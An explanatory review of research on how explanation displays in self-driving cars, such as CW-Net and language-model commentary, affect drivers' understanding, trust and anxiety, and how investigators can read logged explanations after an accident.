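Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in a real car on a closed course, with a safety driver at the wheel, and report three cases.

In the case of the cone, the car repeatedly stopped nearby, and the operator assumed that the cone was the reason. The researchers removed it and the car still stopped, which ruled out the operator's theory without any help from the display. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although there was no vehicle. This false label was useful because it revealed the actual fault, which was that the system was detecting a vehicle that wasn't there.

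In another case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net indicated that it was not. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and that an emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close. After seeing the display, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist. The explanation appropriately reduced the driver's trust in the planner, a result that would count as a failure in a study that measured success only by increases in trust.

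In the remaining case, which involved parked cars, the team used a variant of CW-Net that ran in parallel with the planner. The displayed concepts were therefore less tightly linked to the car's behaviour, so this case is weaker evidence that faithful explanations help.

Three cases show that such a display can correct a driver's beliefs, but not how often it does. The team therefore ran an online study with 120 people who were not driving experts, using situations recorded on the roads of Las Vegas. Participants predicted the car's behaviour much better with the explanations. The preprint gives an effect size of *d* = 1.58, where

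*d* = (difference between the mean scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).

If this compares two groups with normally distributed scores, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 87 per cent of the time. That is a very large effect for a study of this kind. Some of the effect probably comes from the planner, which Tomov describes as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". There is more for an explanation to clear up when a planner behaves oddly.

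It is also unclear how well the benefit would extend to ordinary driving. The preprint and MIT News describe tests on closed courses, though Tomov says the team also collected data on public roads. The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the researchers describe the system on their project page as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner and a limited number of scenarios. Drivers also needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, which they may not have in traffic.

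### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied the effect of wrong explanations when the car drives well. They showed videos of a simulated self-driving car to 232 people in the United States. Some videos showed routine driving and others emergencies, such as a pedestrian jumping into the road. A voice and the dashboard display gave the explanations.

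Each participant watched nine scenarios in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. An accurate explanation might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the version with a wrong reason, the explanation was that the car was braking for a cyclist. In the version with both a wrong action and a wrong reason, it was that the car was merging right because of a cyclist. After each video, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control in that situation.

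| Response | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

After allowing for differences between people and between scenarios, explanations that gave the wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by 1.46 points, and those that gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason lowered it by 2.29 points. Judging by the published standard errors, these drops are roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations.

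The fall in confidence surprised the researchers, because participants had just watched the car drive well. But their doubt may be reasonable. If the network that writes the text also plans the path, confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist is a reason to doubt its perception. The same error is much weaker evidence about the driving when a separate system provides the commentary, as LINGO-1 did. A passenger usually can't tell which kind of system the car has.

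Kaufman and colleagues recommend that designers make sure the car describes its action correctly before working on the reason. Their evidence for this order is weak. The wrong reason alone accounted for more than half of the total drop in both comfort and confidence, and no version paired a wrong action with a right reason. They rely largely on participants' comments and on a comparison within the worst condition, where errors that would have caused a crash if the car had acted on them lowered confidence by a further 0.45 points.

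Participants' general trust in self-driving cars hardly changed over the session, but they felt they understood such cars' decisions less well afterwards. The study had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

A more basic limitation is that the study counts an explanation as accurate if it matches the visible scene. Participants would presumably rate an explanation that cites a visible pedestrian just as highly if the pedestrian had no effect on the car's decision. Their ratings therefore reflect visible errors but don't show whether a plausible explanation gives the real reason for the decision.

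### Vague explanations and anxiety

One way to avoid visible errors is to make explanations less specific. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested this on 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three rides of about four minutes. On one, the spoken explanations were vague, using "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a car and "traffic sign" for a traffic light of any colour. On the other two, the explanations were specific, but one ride had a single wrong explanation out of 22, such as calling a car a van, and the other had 12 out of 24. The errors never affected the driving, which was safe and legal throughout. Participants rated their feelings on a seven-point scale.

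| Average per ride | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Presses of a button for feeling unsafe, anxious or confused | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors made people more anxious than mostly correct specific explanations did, by about 0.8 standard deviations. They also led to three times as many button presses. People wanted to take over significantly more with frequent errors than with vague explanations, but the difference between frequent errors and mostly correct explanations was not significant. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the figures do not support this, since 4.89 and 4.93 are practically the same.

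Vague explanations were about as reassuring as specific, mostly correct ones. A company that wanted calm passengers could therefore make its explanations vaguer instead of improving its perception system, and passengers would lose a warning sign. That might be acceptable for a robotaxi passenger, who has no controls, but it would be a serious loss for a safety driver, who needs to know about the errors that alarmed participants. Omeiza and colleagues similarly distinguish passengers from the remote operators or developers who could use such details.

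### Fluent text and bad driving

Another worry about driving VLAs is that a fluent explanation will make people trust a car that is driving badly. Kaufman and colleagues and Omeiza and colleagues both used only good driving in their studies, so their results do not directly address this.

Studies that used text from language models have mainly tested whether it raises trust. *What's Happening* (2025) tested a system that explains a car's actions to passengers and answers their questions. It reports that trust rose by over 30 per cent in ordinary driving, and by over 8 per cent on average across ordinary driving, low visibility and emergency braking. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the paper reports an increase in all three conditions, but if the 8 per cent is a simple average, trust must have fallen slightly on average across the other two. In *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous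 Driving Assistance* (2025), participants analysed driving scenes themselves, then read an AI system's answers about the same scenes, and completed a trust questionnaire before and after. This shows whether reading the answers changes trust, but researchers would also have to vary the quality of the answers to find out whether people trust good answers more than bad ones.

In a 2024 study of AI outside driving, by Cabitza and colleagues, non-experts tended not to notice errors in explanations and believed the system anyway. Kaufman and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that driving may be different because most adults can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. But many statements in a driving VLA's text are harder to check, such as a claim that a car behind is closing fast or that the light was green a moment ago. Kaufman and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations do not easily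 restore trust in a system that performs badly. Passengers might therefore discount fluent text after a frightening manoeuvre but believe it when a fault has not yet had visible consequences, as in the cyclist case before CW-Net's display revealed the problem.

Trust affects safety mainly through what people do. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) measured the behaviour of 64 drivers in a simulated self-driving car that sometimes required them to take over. Drivers did not take control significantly faster with a display that gave explanations than with a basic one. If half of the drivers used each display, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so a smaller benefit is still possible. The explanations people prefer can also differ from those that help them most. In a 2015 simulator study by Koo and colleagues,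 which Kaufman and colleagues describe, drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but drove more safely when they heard both what it was doing and why.

All of these measurements come from people who were in no danger. Someone who chooses "take control myself" after a 20-second video might do nothing in a real car, or might grab the wheel much sooner. The participants in *What Did My Car Say?* were 23.6 years old on average, and many were students. They saw every scenario three times, which made the errors easy to notice by comparison. Participants in the virtual-reality study could not take over, so the researchers measured only their wish to do so. In both studies, participants had to rate each video or ride afterwards, which gave them a reason to follow the explanations, whereas a real passenger may have stopped reading the screen after a month of uneventful commuting.

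### Reading a logged explanation after an accident

An accident investigator has time to read the explanation but has to determine whether it accounts for a particular movement of the car, which is harder. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and its log from two seconds before the impact contains the sentence "slow down for the pedestrian ahead".

A logged sentence about a pedestrian shows that the model generated that text at that moment. If the video confirms that the pedestrian was there, the sentence is also fairly good evidence that information about the pedestrian reached the part of the network that generates text. It does not show that the planner used that information. In the experiments that edited text and scenes, the text sometimes described an obstacle that the planned path did not account for. If the logged path kept the same speed, the investigator can conclude that the text and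 path were inconsistent, and look for the fault between perception and planning. If the log contains no mention of the pedestrian, the investigator can conclude very little, since short explanations leave out many things that the network has detected.

The car may not have followed the planned path, either. Motional runs experimental planners inside a wrapper, described in *Lab2Car* (2024), that can correct an unsafe plan. In tests on a private track, the wrapper made a car with a learned planner slow or stop successfully in 6 of 8 runs behind another vehicle and all 9 runs in which a vehicle cut in. The planner's explanation cannot account for braking that the wrapper added. In the cyclist case, an investigator with only the video and a plausible sentence about the cyclist would have credited the planner with a stop that the backup system made.

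Even CW-Net's labels need checking. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case from their road tests because the displayed concept turned out not to be the cause of the car's behaviour. A planner that uses many concepts at once can produce this result quite easily. Suppose it stops whenever

0.1 · *c₁* + 2 · *c₂* > 0.5,

where *c₁* is the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" and *c₂* the value for "close to cyclist". If *c₁* is 0.9 and *c₂* is 0.3, the sum is 0.69 and the car stops. A display of the highest value would show the stopped vehicle. But with *c₁* set to zero the sum is still 0.60 and the car stops anyway, while with *c₂* set to zero it is 0.09 and the car drives on. The cyclist value was the decisive one.

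Investigators can run this kind of test on a driving VLA too, if the car has stored the exact version of the model, its images and car-state inputs, the explanation, and the random noise used to generate the path. They could then rerun the decision with the explanation changed or the pedestrian erased and see whether the path changes. They would also need a record of the commands that reached the brakes and steering, and of which component sent them. A log with all this would be far more useful than the explanation alone, and would still be useful if the explanation were missing or false.

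Omeiza and colleagues cite Article 12 of the European Union's data protection regulation as one reason for cars to explain their decisions. But that article covers how organisations inform people about the use of their personal data, and does not deal with recording why a car braked. Tomov writes that technology like CW-Net "could transition from research to a requirement" as regulators request more transparency, which suggests that Motional does not yet consider it a requirement. If a law required only a readable reason, companies could easily comply by giving a plausible reason that was not the real basis for the car's decision.
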